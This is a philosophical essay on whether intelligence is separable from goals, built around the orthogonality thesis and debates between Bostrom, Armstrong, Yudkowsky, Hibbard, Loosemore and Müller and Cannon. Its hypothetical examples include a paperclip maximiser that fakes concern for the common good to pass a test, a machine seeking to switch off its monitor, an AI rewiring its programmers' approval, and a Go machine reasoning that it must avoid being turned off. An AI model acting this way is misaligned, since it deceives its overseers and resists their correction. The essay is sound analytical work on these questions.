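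Two machines could make equally good paperclips even if engineers programmed every movement of the first and the second learned by watching someone bend wire for an hour. Chollet would call the second machine more intelligent, and we would probably see why when a new kind of wire arrived. Legg and Hutter would rate the machines as equally intelligent if they earned the same rewards in every environment. They say it doesn't matter whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of ready-made answers.

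The paperclip maximiser should do well on Chollet's definition if it learns new engineering quickly. Its goal doesn't count against it, although our goals may affect the range of tasks we choose. Chollet thinks we should compare general AI with human intelligence, and his ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. A maximiser might refuse to attempt them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals, and doesn't settle whether intelligence requires anything more than doing set tasks.

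Psychologists who study mental tests usually define intelligence without mentioning goals. For example, *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement by Gottfredson, describes it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. The *Wall Street Journal* printed the statement in 1994, and the journal *Intelligence* reprinted it in 1997. Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign it, and 52 did. Only four of those who explained their refusal objected to its conception of intelligence, but Gottfredson chose whom to invite, so the responses are weak evidence about the whole field. The statement is notorious mainly for its claims about race and IQ, which are not at issue here.

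On this definition, someone who sold his house to buy a stamp would not count as less intelligent, though we might respect him less. According to Gottfredson's statement, intelligence tests don't measure character or personality and aren't meant to. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that they leave out rationality as well. Gottfredson also writes that research on intelligence can't determine our goals and can only help us estimate how likely we are to reach them, and with what side effects.

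The maximiser reasons, plans and learns, so it is intelligent in Gottfredson's sense. We couldn't give it an IQ, however, because an IQ compares one person's performance with that of a larger group. Legg and Hutter point out that this kind of comparison makes little sense for machines, since some might be many times more capable than others.

### Building in the common good

The psychologist Robert Sternberg has defined intelligence in different ways, and the maximiser is intelligent by one definition but not by another. Legg and Hutter quote an early version, in which intelligence is "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life". Sternberg had in mind people who want to be basketball players or actresses, and he added that the skill operates within a person's society and culture. Without that condition, the maximiser would easily count as intelligent under this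 definition.

Such an agent fails Sternberg's later definition of intelligence. In his book *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he defines adaptive intelligence as the use of collective talent in the service of the common good. In a 2021 article with the same title, he gives the example of an employee who invents a profitable industrial process and earns a raise and a promotion. The employee has acted intelligently in their own short-term interest, but if the process pollutes the environment, they haven't acted "adaptively intelligently". Sternberg says the same of officials who protect their jobs by covering up a case of sexual harassment.

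Adaptive intelligence has creative, analytical, practical and wisdom-based parts. The maximiser could have new ideas, check that they made sense and talk people into carrying them out. It would fail only on wisdom, which Sternberg defines as using positive ethical values to seek a common good by balancing one's own interests against those of others, over both the long and short term.

Sternberg makes the concept so demanding because psychologists have often defined intelligence as adaptation to the environment, and he asks why a species that destroys its own habitat should call itself intelligent. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* considers other explanations for the destruction, including that people act against their biological interests because of something other than their intelligence. On that view, the polluting inventor is highly intelligent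 and also greedy. Sternberg could agree with every fact in this description, so the disagreement looks verbal by Chalmers's test, apart from its consequences for schools. Sternberg wants schools to teach and test the wider set of abilities, and calling all of it "intelligence" may help him persuade them.

Even his tests might not identify a maximiser. In one problem, an entrepreneur has tried a slimming supplement on 200 people, half of whom took a placebo. After three months, the supplement group had lost an average of 21 pounds and the placebo group had lost 1 pound. The person taking the test has to advise an investor who is considering putting in $5.5 million. A good answer includes asking whether anyone has studied the side effects, whether the supplement is addictive and whether it is safe for children.

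A paperclip maximiser that needed a university place to gain access to a wire factory would ask all these questions. It could get a good mark just by knowing what a person concerned for the common good would say. To find out whether it shared that concern, examiners would have to see what it did when nothing depended on their opinion.

### Loosemore's complaint

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, complains that Legg and Hutter "legislate away" the ordinary meaning of intelligence. He thinks a definition should begin with what billions of human minds already do. If a person suggested rewiring our brains so that we were happiest sitting in bottles, most of us would question that person's sanity. Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for having the same idea, and he calls the definition that allows this a "sleight of hand". He accepts replacing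 an everyday definition with a more rigorous one only if the new version clarifies and simplifies the old.

Legg and Hutter drew their definition from what psychologists had said about humans, and the work of theirs that Loosemore cites is a collection of other people's definitions. Their formula also partly passes Loosemore's own test, since it explains why a computer that can beat a chess champion may have very little general intelligence, and why the dim person who survives the banknote game isn't clever.

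He is right in other respects. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. A definition that might rate people as rather unintelligent differs somewhat from the ordinary meaning of the word. It also ranks an agent that skilfully avoids reward below one that acts at random, which is another awkward result.

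Even if we use "intelligent" as Loosemore does, a machine with that plan might still be able to put us in bottles. The choice of word also wouldn't affect his prediction that such a machine would repair itself.

His example persuades us partly because we assume that the person with the bottles wants roughly what we want, in which case their reasoning must have gone badly wrong. But the plan might be well thought out if they wanted something quite different.

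### Odd goals or bad planning

For any behaviour, we can invent a goal that it serves perfectly, even if that goal is only to behave in exactly that way. So if we can assign people any goal we like, we can't call anyone incompetent. A man who stands at a bus stop all morning and lets every bus go by may be very bad at catching buses, but he may also be doing exactly what he intends if his goal is to stand there. Similarly, a chess player who always loses in ten moves is highly skilled if the goal is to lose quickly.

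In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this problem precise. They were interested in AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. This would be fairly easy if people always did what is best for their goals, but people make mistakes that follow patterns.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. Its reward function, R, scores how good each action is in each situation. Its planner, p, contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, and turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. So p(R) = π, and an observer who knows π has to infer p and R from it.

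Imagine a robot that sorts pebbles all day. It puts light pebbles on the left and dark ones on the right, except that it puts wet light pebbles on the right too, because water makes them look darker. At least five accounts of the robot fit everything it does:

- It wants light and dark pebbles in separate piles, but it doesn't allow for the water.
- It wants to make exactly the movements that it makes, wet pebbles included, and it never makes a mistake.
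- It wants nothing, and would make the same movements whatever it wanted.
- It hates every movement it makes, and always chooses the action that it likes least.
- It wants the colours mixed, but it plans backwards and so keeps separating them. The wet pebbles are its only successes.

The robot is flawless on the second account, has no goal that it could fail to achieve on the third, and is as bad as an agent can be on the fourth. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, however unlikely, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. Watching the robot for longer can't show which account is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

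Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do. Any complete account of the robot's planner and goal lets us calculate its behaviour, so the account can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The second, third and fourth accounts are hardly longer than this minimum, because they only add something like "and that's what it wants" or "and it wants nothing" to a description of the behaviour. The sensible first account is longer, because it has to specify what the robot is aiming at and how it falls short. The fifth account is the first with two minus signs added, one on the goal and one on the planner, so simplicity gives us almost no reason to choose between them.

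This result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, and their arguments are mostly informal. The conjecture is plausible for people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to cover how strong it is in each case and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A robot with one flaw is much simpler, so the sensible account might be nearly as short as the others. Even then, we couldn't use simplicity to determine whether the robot loves or hates tidy piles.

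The second account can't predict what the robot will do tomorrow if it only lists past movements. But once we have a rule that predicts tomorrow's movements, we can restate the second account as the claim that the robot wants to follow that rule.

A wrong guess about the robot's goal could do harm. To help the robot, we might bring it a bucket of dry pebbles to sort or kick over its piles, depending on our guess. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever a helper does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the maximum possible loss.

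We can't calculate an agent's optimisation power without knowing how it ranks outcomes, so if we are unsure what the robot wants, we are also unsure of its score. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem because the tester assigns the reward and only has to add it up. However, a low score on their measure doesn't show whether the agent tried to earn the reward and failed or never tried.

This problem doesn't arise for the imagined paperclip maximiser either, because Bostrom specifies its goal. But when someone says that a real person or machine is brilliant and has a terrible goal, we need to ask how they know it isn't pursuing an ordinary goal badly.

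### Evidence that could separate them

We could look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money, she has worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold those two cards. If she wants Bob, she has concluded from his manner that he does hold them, and she is letting him win to flatter him. These opposite goals lead to the same move.

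If Alice were a program, we could read it to see whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called if that was above one half, or estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called if it was below one half. We could also open up the pebble robot. A fixed list of arm movements would suggest that it wants nothing, while a stored picture of two tidy piles, which it compared with the real ones, would suggest that it wants tidy piles. We would still have to check that the picture showed what the robot was aiming at and not what it was trying to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise warn that the names of the parts in Alice's program may not mean what they seem to mean.

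We could also give the robot a sensor that sees through the water. If it then stopped misplacing the wet pebbles, it was probably trying to make two piles of different colours. If it ignored the sensor, its goal may have been to make its usual movements. This experiment doesn't rule out the robot that plans backwards, which might also use the sensor and end up even further from what it wanted. But that robot has to be as good at telling light pebbles from dark ones as a robot that plans sensibly, so we would still learn something about its abilities. We could rule it out by assuming that agents don't reliably choose what they like least. That assumption seems safe, since it's hard to think why anyone would build a robot that did.

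It is still an assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we need some assumptions of this kind. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and can't come from observation alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions, though not all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

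The agent's history also helps. If we know an engineer built the robot to separate light pebbles from dark ones, the first account becomes much more likely. But history is a poor guide if the robot's goal may be corrupted.

Finally, we could ask the agent whether it hates its goal. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts both take the drug, but only the unwilling one will tell us he hates it. We usually believe him because we assume that people have some idea of what they want and often say so honestly. That assumption would be riskier for a machine that had learned to talk by imitating people, since it might say it hated its goal whether or not it did.

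## The case for separating intelligence from goals

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a planner and a reward function, as if any planner could go with any goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is similar. He writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

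Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He chose this meaning because he wanted to work out what different kinds of machine would do, and a machine can have a great effect on the world whether or not its behaviour is prudent or moral. The definition also lets him avoid some objections. He can accept, for instance, that it is irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays, as long as someone with this attitude can still plan well.

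Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't prove his thesis, because a definition can't show that anything fits it. Defining strength as the ability to lift heavy things doesn't prove that a mouse could be strong. Likewise, it might turn out that nothing with a worthless goal could be very good at planning.

Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any level of intelligence can go with "more or less" any final goal, which leaves room for some exceptions. A very unintelligent agent may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to the way the agent makes decisions, or it isn't the agent's goal, and that connection may take some processing power. These two exceptions mainly limit what unintelligent agents can want, so they don't rule out a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser. The third exception is that an intelligent agent that can modify itself,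 and urgently wants to be stupid, might not stay intelligent for long.

### Hume and three alternatives

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, can't move anyone to act without a desire. For example, someone who knows that the kettle is boiling won't get up unless they also want something, such as tea or an end to the noise.

Bostrom uses Hume's view against an argument that runs as follows:

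1. A sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, such as the belief that turning a planet into paperclips is a terrible waste.
2. Those beliefs would necessarily give the agent certain motives.
3. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would have those motives, and couldn't have just any final goal.

If Hume is right, the second step is false. The maximiser could believe that it was wasting the planet and carry on bending wire.

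Since philosophers still dispute Hume's view, Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. A man may feel some pull from the thought that he ought to visit his mother, and still stay at home because he wants to watch the football more.
- Even unlimited intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
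- Engineers might be able to build a highly intelligent system with nothing in it that works like a human belief or desire, in which case a rule about how beliefs produce motives wouldn't apply.

Anyone who relies on the three-step argument has to rule out all of these possibilities, even though Bostrom doesn't show that any of them is true. The overriding desire is probably the hardest to rule out, because moral beliefs would have to outweigh every possible competing desire, not just influence what an agent does. The missing belief is less convincing by itself, because a superintelligence could read everything that humans have written about ethics. Someone defending that possibility would have to explain what the superintelligence still failed to believe.

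### A fortune for every paperclip

Hume's view removes an obstacle, but it gives us no positive reason to think that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. Arbital's online reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* offers one. In its thought experiment, aliens credibly promise us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would then estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for the plan that produced the most. We would build factories and study metals, and we would keep eating, because we couldn't make paperclips if we starved.

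Being paid would give us a reason to calculate how to make paperclips, but it wouldn't help us do the calculations. The same plan would produce just as many paperclips if nobody paid us. So it seems that another agent could do the same calculations just because it wanted paperclips.

Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake is possible. In the strong form, this agent also needn't be inefficient, complicated or warped, because wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them. Neither form implies that an agent could succeed at goals that no one could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

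The strong form could be false. A paperclip maximiser might keep making paperclips only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the same blind spot might make it a worse engineer. Humans working for the aliens' money wouldn't need the blind spot, so they could outdo it. Arbital accepts that this would refute the strong form. A critic therefore needs to name something useful that a paid paperclip maker can do but a paperclip maximiser can't.

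One objection is that an agent with a narrow goal would lack curiosity. A person who enjoys physics may discover something about magnetism that later improves every factory, while a machine interested only in paperclips would seem to have no reason to look. Arbital argues that if we can predict that physics will help make paperclips, a machine that predicts at least as well as we do can too, and it would study magnetism for that reason. Nobody can foresee the use of every discovery, but the machine could still notice that wide exploration tends to be useful and set aside some time for it.

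A doubter might also say that this kind of reasoning proves too much. Some possible minds must think that 2 + 2 = 5, yet we don't expect to find a brilliant engineer among them. Arbital concedes that this is a good reply to one common argument for the thesis, which appeals only to the number of possible minds. On that argument, if a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, and nearly any goal should turn up somewhere among them. But that number gives us no reason to think that the minds with odd goals will be good at thinking.

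This reply doesn't defeat the payment argument, because a false belief about arithmetic spoils plans in a way that a strange desire doesn't. A machine that needs two coils of wire for each of two presses will order five if it thinks that 2 + 2 = 5, but wanting paperclips doesn't make it miscount.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, thought that 99% confidence in the orthogonality thesis was much too high if the thesis covers agents that think as efficiently as possible. He would call it "very likely" if it required only that an agent with a given goal could be half as efficient as the best. He worried, among other things, that highly capable machines might be able to keep only goals about their own sense data, such as a high reward signal. He also thought that human values were more likely than paperclips to be a goal that a brilliant machine couldn't have. If the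 thesis failed in that way, a superintelligence might be unable to be kind, rather than certain to be kind, as some people who hope the thesis is false expect.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis at greater length, but begins by admitting that it is false "taken literally", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't remain efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient. The reference can be indirect, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. An agent could even want to prove a mathematical statement that a more intelligent version of itself would be unable to prove, so becoming more intelligent would prevent it from achieving its goal.

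Armstrong excludes these goals, along with any that are too complex to use. No agent could function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years to check what the goal was. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal. He makes no claim about whether an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

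Armstrong starts with agents that could exist only in theory. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, can pursue any measurable goal, because we can in principle turn any such goal into a reward signal. He then imagines asking an AIXI-like being to design an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. He argues that the result would be a highly intelligent real-world agent with that goal.

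This doesn't quite follow. The being would produce the best agent for the job, but if worthless goals cripple minds of ordinary size, the best agent with such a goal might be mediocre. Or the being might do better by designing an agent that wanted something else and made paperclips for pay.

Armstrong relies more on how much someone must believe to deny the thesis. They must believe that, for some goal, neither training nor evolution could ever produce a highly efficient agent with that goal. They must also believe that a rich human society with every incentive and a million years couldn't design one. These are bold claims to make about any goal that a person could explain in a sentence.

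Armstrong next considers AI with roughly human abilities. People have had goals as different as those of saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and he thinks we could give a human-level AI any goal that even one human has had, for example by digitally copying that person's brain. Since perhaps no human has ever wanted above all to maximise paperclips, he also suggests ways to extend the range. Most people threatened with a gun will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Engineers could build a similar threat into a machine. Its main part would be intelligent and would want above all to survive, and a simple monitor would count paperclips and punish that part whenever the count was too low.

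From the outside, this machine would look like a paperclip maximiser. But its intelligent part wants paperclips only in order to survive, and would presumably spend some time looking for a way to switch off the monitor. Armstrong suggests that a human-like mind might adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages side with their captors. Until that happens, the machine is better evidence that a capable system can serve any goal than that a capable mind can have any goal for its own sake.

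Armstrong describes two ways the thesis could fail for superhuman AI. Under "incompleteness", no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Under "convergence", every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds convergence very unlikely, and thinks it appeals to people mainly because of how they phrase it. It sounds reasonable to say that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but absurd to say that all very efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He cites an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

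Armstrong also describes an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI that wanted paperclips could ask the oracle which action would produce the most of them, and the pair would act as a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Armstrong concludes that if the thesis is false, nobody can build an oracle. A critic could reply that an oracle might be possible but would stop answering once it realised what the questions were for, but would then have to explain why nobody could build one that kept answering.

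Armstrong admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker than his case against convergence, and that he hasn't proved the thesis for agents we could build. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he claimed that if we could build human-level AI at all, we could give it more or less any goal. The published version claims, more cautiously, that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little.

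### Possible, easy and likely

We can ask three separate questions about a brilliant agent with a worthless goal: whether it is possible, whether it is easy to build, and whether it is what we are likely to get. Similarly, a sports car can be any colour, and beige paint is as easy to apply as red, but if buyers prefer red, most sports cars will probably be red.

Hume's view and Bostrom's three alternatives support only the claim that such an agent is possible. The payment argument also suggests that the agent needn't be any less competent than one with a better goal. Armstrong's human-level examples concern what we could build if we could build AI at all. None of these arguments shows how likely a real machine is to have a terrible goal, which depends on who builds it and how.

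They also don't show that such a machine would be easy to build. Bostrom says that even if we knew how to make a machine superintelligent, it might be hard to give it a goal of our choosing, whether arbitrary or kind. Arbital mentions formal designs that work with any goal, but as of early 2017 the most advanced of them needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially. For example, a machine that needs 2^(2^n) steps for a problem of size n needs 256 steps when n is 3 and more than 4 billion when n is 5.

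Bostrom says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, than one with human-like values. If he is right, intelligence and goals may be related in practice, because the first highly capable machines would tend to have simple goals. But most developers want to avoid a catastrophe, so they will try hard to avoid such goals. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from particular teams using particular methods, which will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so arguing that AI will probably be hostile requires further evidence.

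### Tiny smiling faces

Many people feel that a brilliant agent would notice that its goal was a mistake. Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this for years. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines, to reward them whenever people were happy.

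Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence of this kind could satisfy itself with quintillions of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied on a mailing list, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that the essence of intelligence is a simulation model of the world. Three years later, in a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with microscopic smiley faces and asked whether the machine would cover the galaxy with them. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumed that the machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

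Yudkowsky (2006) answered in *Re: Two draft papers* that "The AI *is* the code," so nobody hands it the code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing. He also thought the smileys looked foolish only compared with the outcome the programmers had wanted.

In a later post, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky distinguishes telling two things apart from putting them in the right category. A computer can tell two pictures apart just by comparing their pixels, but it needs a rule to decide which pictures count as smiles. A 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for dividing them into smiles and everything else.

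Suppose the programmers show the machine three smiling people labelled "smile", then some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "not smile". These examples fit the rule that only human smiles count, but they fit equally well the rule that microscopic smileys count too, because no example included one. The machine may not generalise as the programmers would, so it could learn the second rule. It could still tell which faces belong to people, just as someone who likes both real and plastic flowers can tell which are real.

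Hibbard (2006) replied on the mailing list that Yudkowsky had relied on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks, and hadn't demonstrated a general problem. Hibbard expected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do. His complaint about the examples is reasonable for some of Yudkowsky's evidence. One example is a story, which Yudkowsky admits may not be true, about an army neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

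But better recognition wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a machine could still go wrong without misclassifying anything. Yudkowsky points out that even if the machine had exactly our concept of a human smile, it could fix people's faces in a permanent grin.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a similar mistake. He had come to think that an AI designed to value people's long-term satisfaction would modify them to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about smiley faces and called it moot. But his admission concedes much of what Yudkowsky's argument required, since an AI could understand people well enough to redesign them and still pursue its goal in a way its designers would hate.

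A highly intelligent machine programmed to make us smile would know what we meant by that goal but would pursue smiles instead, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book. According to an article from IEET, if the programmers forbade the machine to interfere directly with our facial muscles, it could take control of the part of the brain that moves them. It would understand why they had added the rule, but respecting that reason would not be part of its goal.

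### The machine that knows it makes mistakes

Loosemore sides with Hibbard. In a forum post, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he describes Hibbard's reaction as the majority lay opinion. He complains that we would question the sanity of anyone who suggested keeping us happy in bottles. This complaint is partly about the word "intelligent", but he also has an argument about how the machine would behave.

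It concerns an AI that is supposed to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip:

1. The AI knows that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts may not match the world, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to stop searching before it has considered everything.
2. The programmers tell it that the drip is violently at odds with what they intended, and that a design error with this result is a perfect example of the mistakes it knows it can make.
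3. If the AI says that it doesn't care, it must be treating its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. No coherent, intelligent system could tolerate such a conflict between what it knows about itself and what it does. It would notice the conflict and redesign itself to remove it.

Loosemore says he requires only that the machine be consistent, not that it think like a human or share human values.

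The first step is surely right, and it is a sound objection to some imagined machines. An AI that could never reconsider a conclusion would be bad at almost everything. The paperclip maximiser would have a good reason to get rid of such rigidity, since every mistake it refused to correct would leave it with fewer paperclips.

But the second step doesn't distinguish a mistake by the AI from a mistake by its programmers. Suppose a couple take their six-year-old daughter to a slaughterhouse to prepare her to take over the family butcher's shop, and she becomes a lifelong vegetarian. She understands exactly what they intended, and she knows that she is often wrong about things, but she doesn't conclude that her concern for animals is a reasoning error. Her concern resulted from her parents' mistake, not her own.

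The AI could be in the same position. If its goal is to raise the level of dopamine in human brains, it can check its predictions carefully, admit that any of them might be wrong, and still not care what the programmers wanted. It can learn something about their intentions from their protest, and it may be useful to know that they might try to switch it off. But the protest doesn't show that the drip will fail to raise dopamine. So the AI can be consistent but unsafe, and the redesign Loosemore predicts could improve its reasoning without changing its goal.

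### Where Loosemore is right

The reply depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is human happiness in the full sense the programmers intended, the AI may be wrong about what happiness involves. People's horror at the drip would then be good evidence that it had misunderstood, and ignoring that evidence would be incompetent.

The same is true of an AI whose final goal is to do what its makers intend. It can't claim to understand their intentions without sharing them, because its goal is to carry them out. If it went ahead with the drip after its makers had explained what they meant, it would be failing by its own standards.

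Yudkowsky is less confident that such a goal would work, because programmers can specify it wrongly too. In a passage Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky considers an AI that tries to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code. The AI might do this most fully by rewiring their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore finds this odd, and asks why, if the AI is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts, it rewired their brains before asking them.

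The two sides seem to be right about different machines. An AI that has to ask before doing anything must ask the programmers before kidnapping them, and they will say no. But if the AI only tries to increase the amount of approval it gets, it has no reason to ask first. "Check with us" could describe either machine, so a designer would need to be clear about which one they were building.

An AI that is uncertain about its goal would also have reason to listen. Suppose it wants to give its programmers what they want, and thinks there is a 90% chance that they want pleasure above all else. The drip is worth 10 if they do and −1,000 if they don't, so going ahead without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −91. Now suppose that asking first reduces the value by 1 and always gets a truthful answer. The AI would go ahead only if the programmers said yes, so asking has an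 expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8. If it were certain that they wanted pleasure above all else, it would expect 10 from going ahead and 9 from asking, so it wouldn't ask.

This AI's awareness of its own fallibility does what Loosemore hopes, because the AI knows it could be wrong about what to aim for. But its final goal is still to give the programmers what they want, and if they had made a mistake in giving it that goal, it would be in the same position as the butcher's daughter.

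Loosemore also thinks that doomsday stories assume an unlikely kind of machine, one that reasons in explicit logical steps and maximises a single measure of value. He prefers a design in which many weak constraints act on each decision at once, as he believes they do in the human brain. A plan to drug everybody would conflict with many of these constraints, so one badly chosen goal couldn't easily lead the machine to adopt it. He wrote in 2014 that about seven billion human minds worked this way, while no general-purpose machine used the logical design. The neural networks behind today's leading AI systems resemble his design more than the logical one.

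This argument is about which machines we are likely to build, so it is compatible with the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. How reassuring it is depends on the constraints. Having a human brain, for example, did not prevent Ted Kaczynski or Shirō Ishii, two of the scientists Armstrong cites, from doing evil things.

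## Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at choosing means, so by his definition a paperclip maximiser can be just as intelligent if it never asks whether paperclips are worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that anyone who fears such a machine is imagining a broader kind of intelligence, which would enable an agent to ask this question.

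They reconstruct the usual argument for thinking that AI might wipe out humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is a risk to humanity's existence.

### Two meanings of one word

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise needs general intelligence, the kind that people have, because a superintelligence that outdoes us in nearly every field seems to be a better version of a mind like ours. The second needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal, which is much the same as competence. An argument that changes the meaning of a word is invalid, just as it would be invalid to conclude that cricketers hit balls with something that can fly because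 they hit balls with bats and bats can fly.

Saying that instrumental intelligence is part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the second premise would then mean only that one part of the AI's intelligence can serve any goal. The AI might still use another part to reject the goal.

We could try to repair the argument by using instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has plenty of instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody because it has no model of the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as its need for electricity and the possibility of bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon think a machine that could do this would have general intelligence, and they see no reason why it couldn't question its goal as well.

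They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

But the general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war. She has changed an instrumental goal to serve another goal, and a paperclip maximiser could do that too. It might close a factory it had spent years building if the metal would make more paperclips elsewhere. The comparison shows that a dangerous machine must be able to revise its plans, but not that it would revise its final goal.

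Müller and Cannon could define general intelligence to include the ability to revise bad final goals, but that definition wouldn't limit what a machine without this ability could do. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, though they don't count this as the risk from superintelligence that the original argument describes.

### A machine that plays Go

Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a machine with superhuman instrumental intelligence that wants only to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to have thoughts like these:

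- I can win if I bribe my opponent, so I will rob a bank and pay her.
- I can't win if somebody turns me off.
- I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances of winning.

But they seem to assume that it could never reach thoughts like these:

- Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- Stabbing my opponent would hurt her, so I should avoid it, other things being equal.
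- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that a machine that can work out so much would stop before realising that its own goal was worth thinking about.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a thought can be accessible to a machine in two senses. The machine may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can, including everything on the second list. But intelligence includes rejecting false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to this machine, and sparing humanity would not change the number of wins, then the thought that sparing humanity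 is better is false, and the machine would reject it because it reasons well.

This reply gives "better" a very odd meaning. A machine that had read our books would know that people who call killing bad aren't talking about Go. Häggström allows for other meanings, and says the machine might well agree that killing everybody would break the Ten Commandments, or leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering. It would carry on anyway, because it cares only about Go.

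Some thoughts on the second list are also partly factual. A machine that didn't know that stabbing hurts would be bad at predicting what people do when they see a knife. So the important distinction is between what the machine believes and what it wants, rather than between thoughts it can and can't have. That distinction isn't arbitrary, although some philosophers doubt that beliefs and wants are as separate as Häggström's reply requires.

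### Four ways of resisting

According to Müller and Cannon, somebody who thinks that a generally intelligent agent could keep a terrible goal has to say one of four things:

1. The agent can't reflect on its goals.
2. It can reflect on them, but doesn't.
3. It reflects on them, but never revises them.
4. It revises them, but doesn't act on the revised goals.

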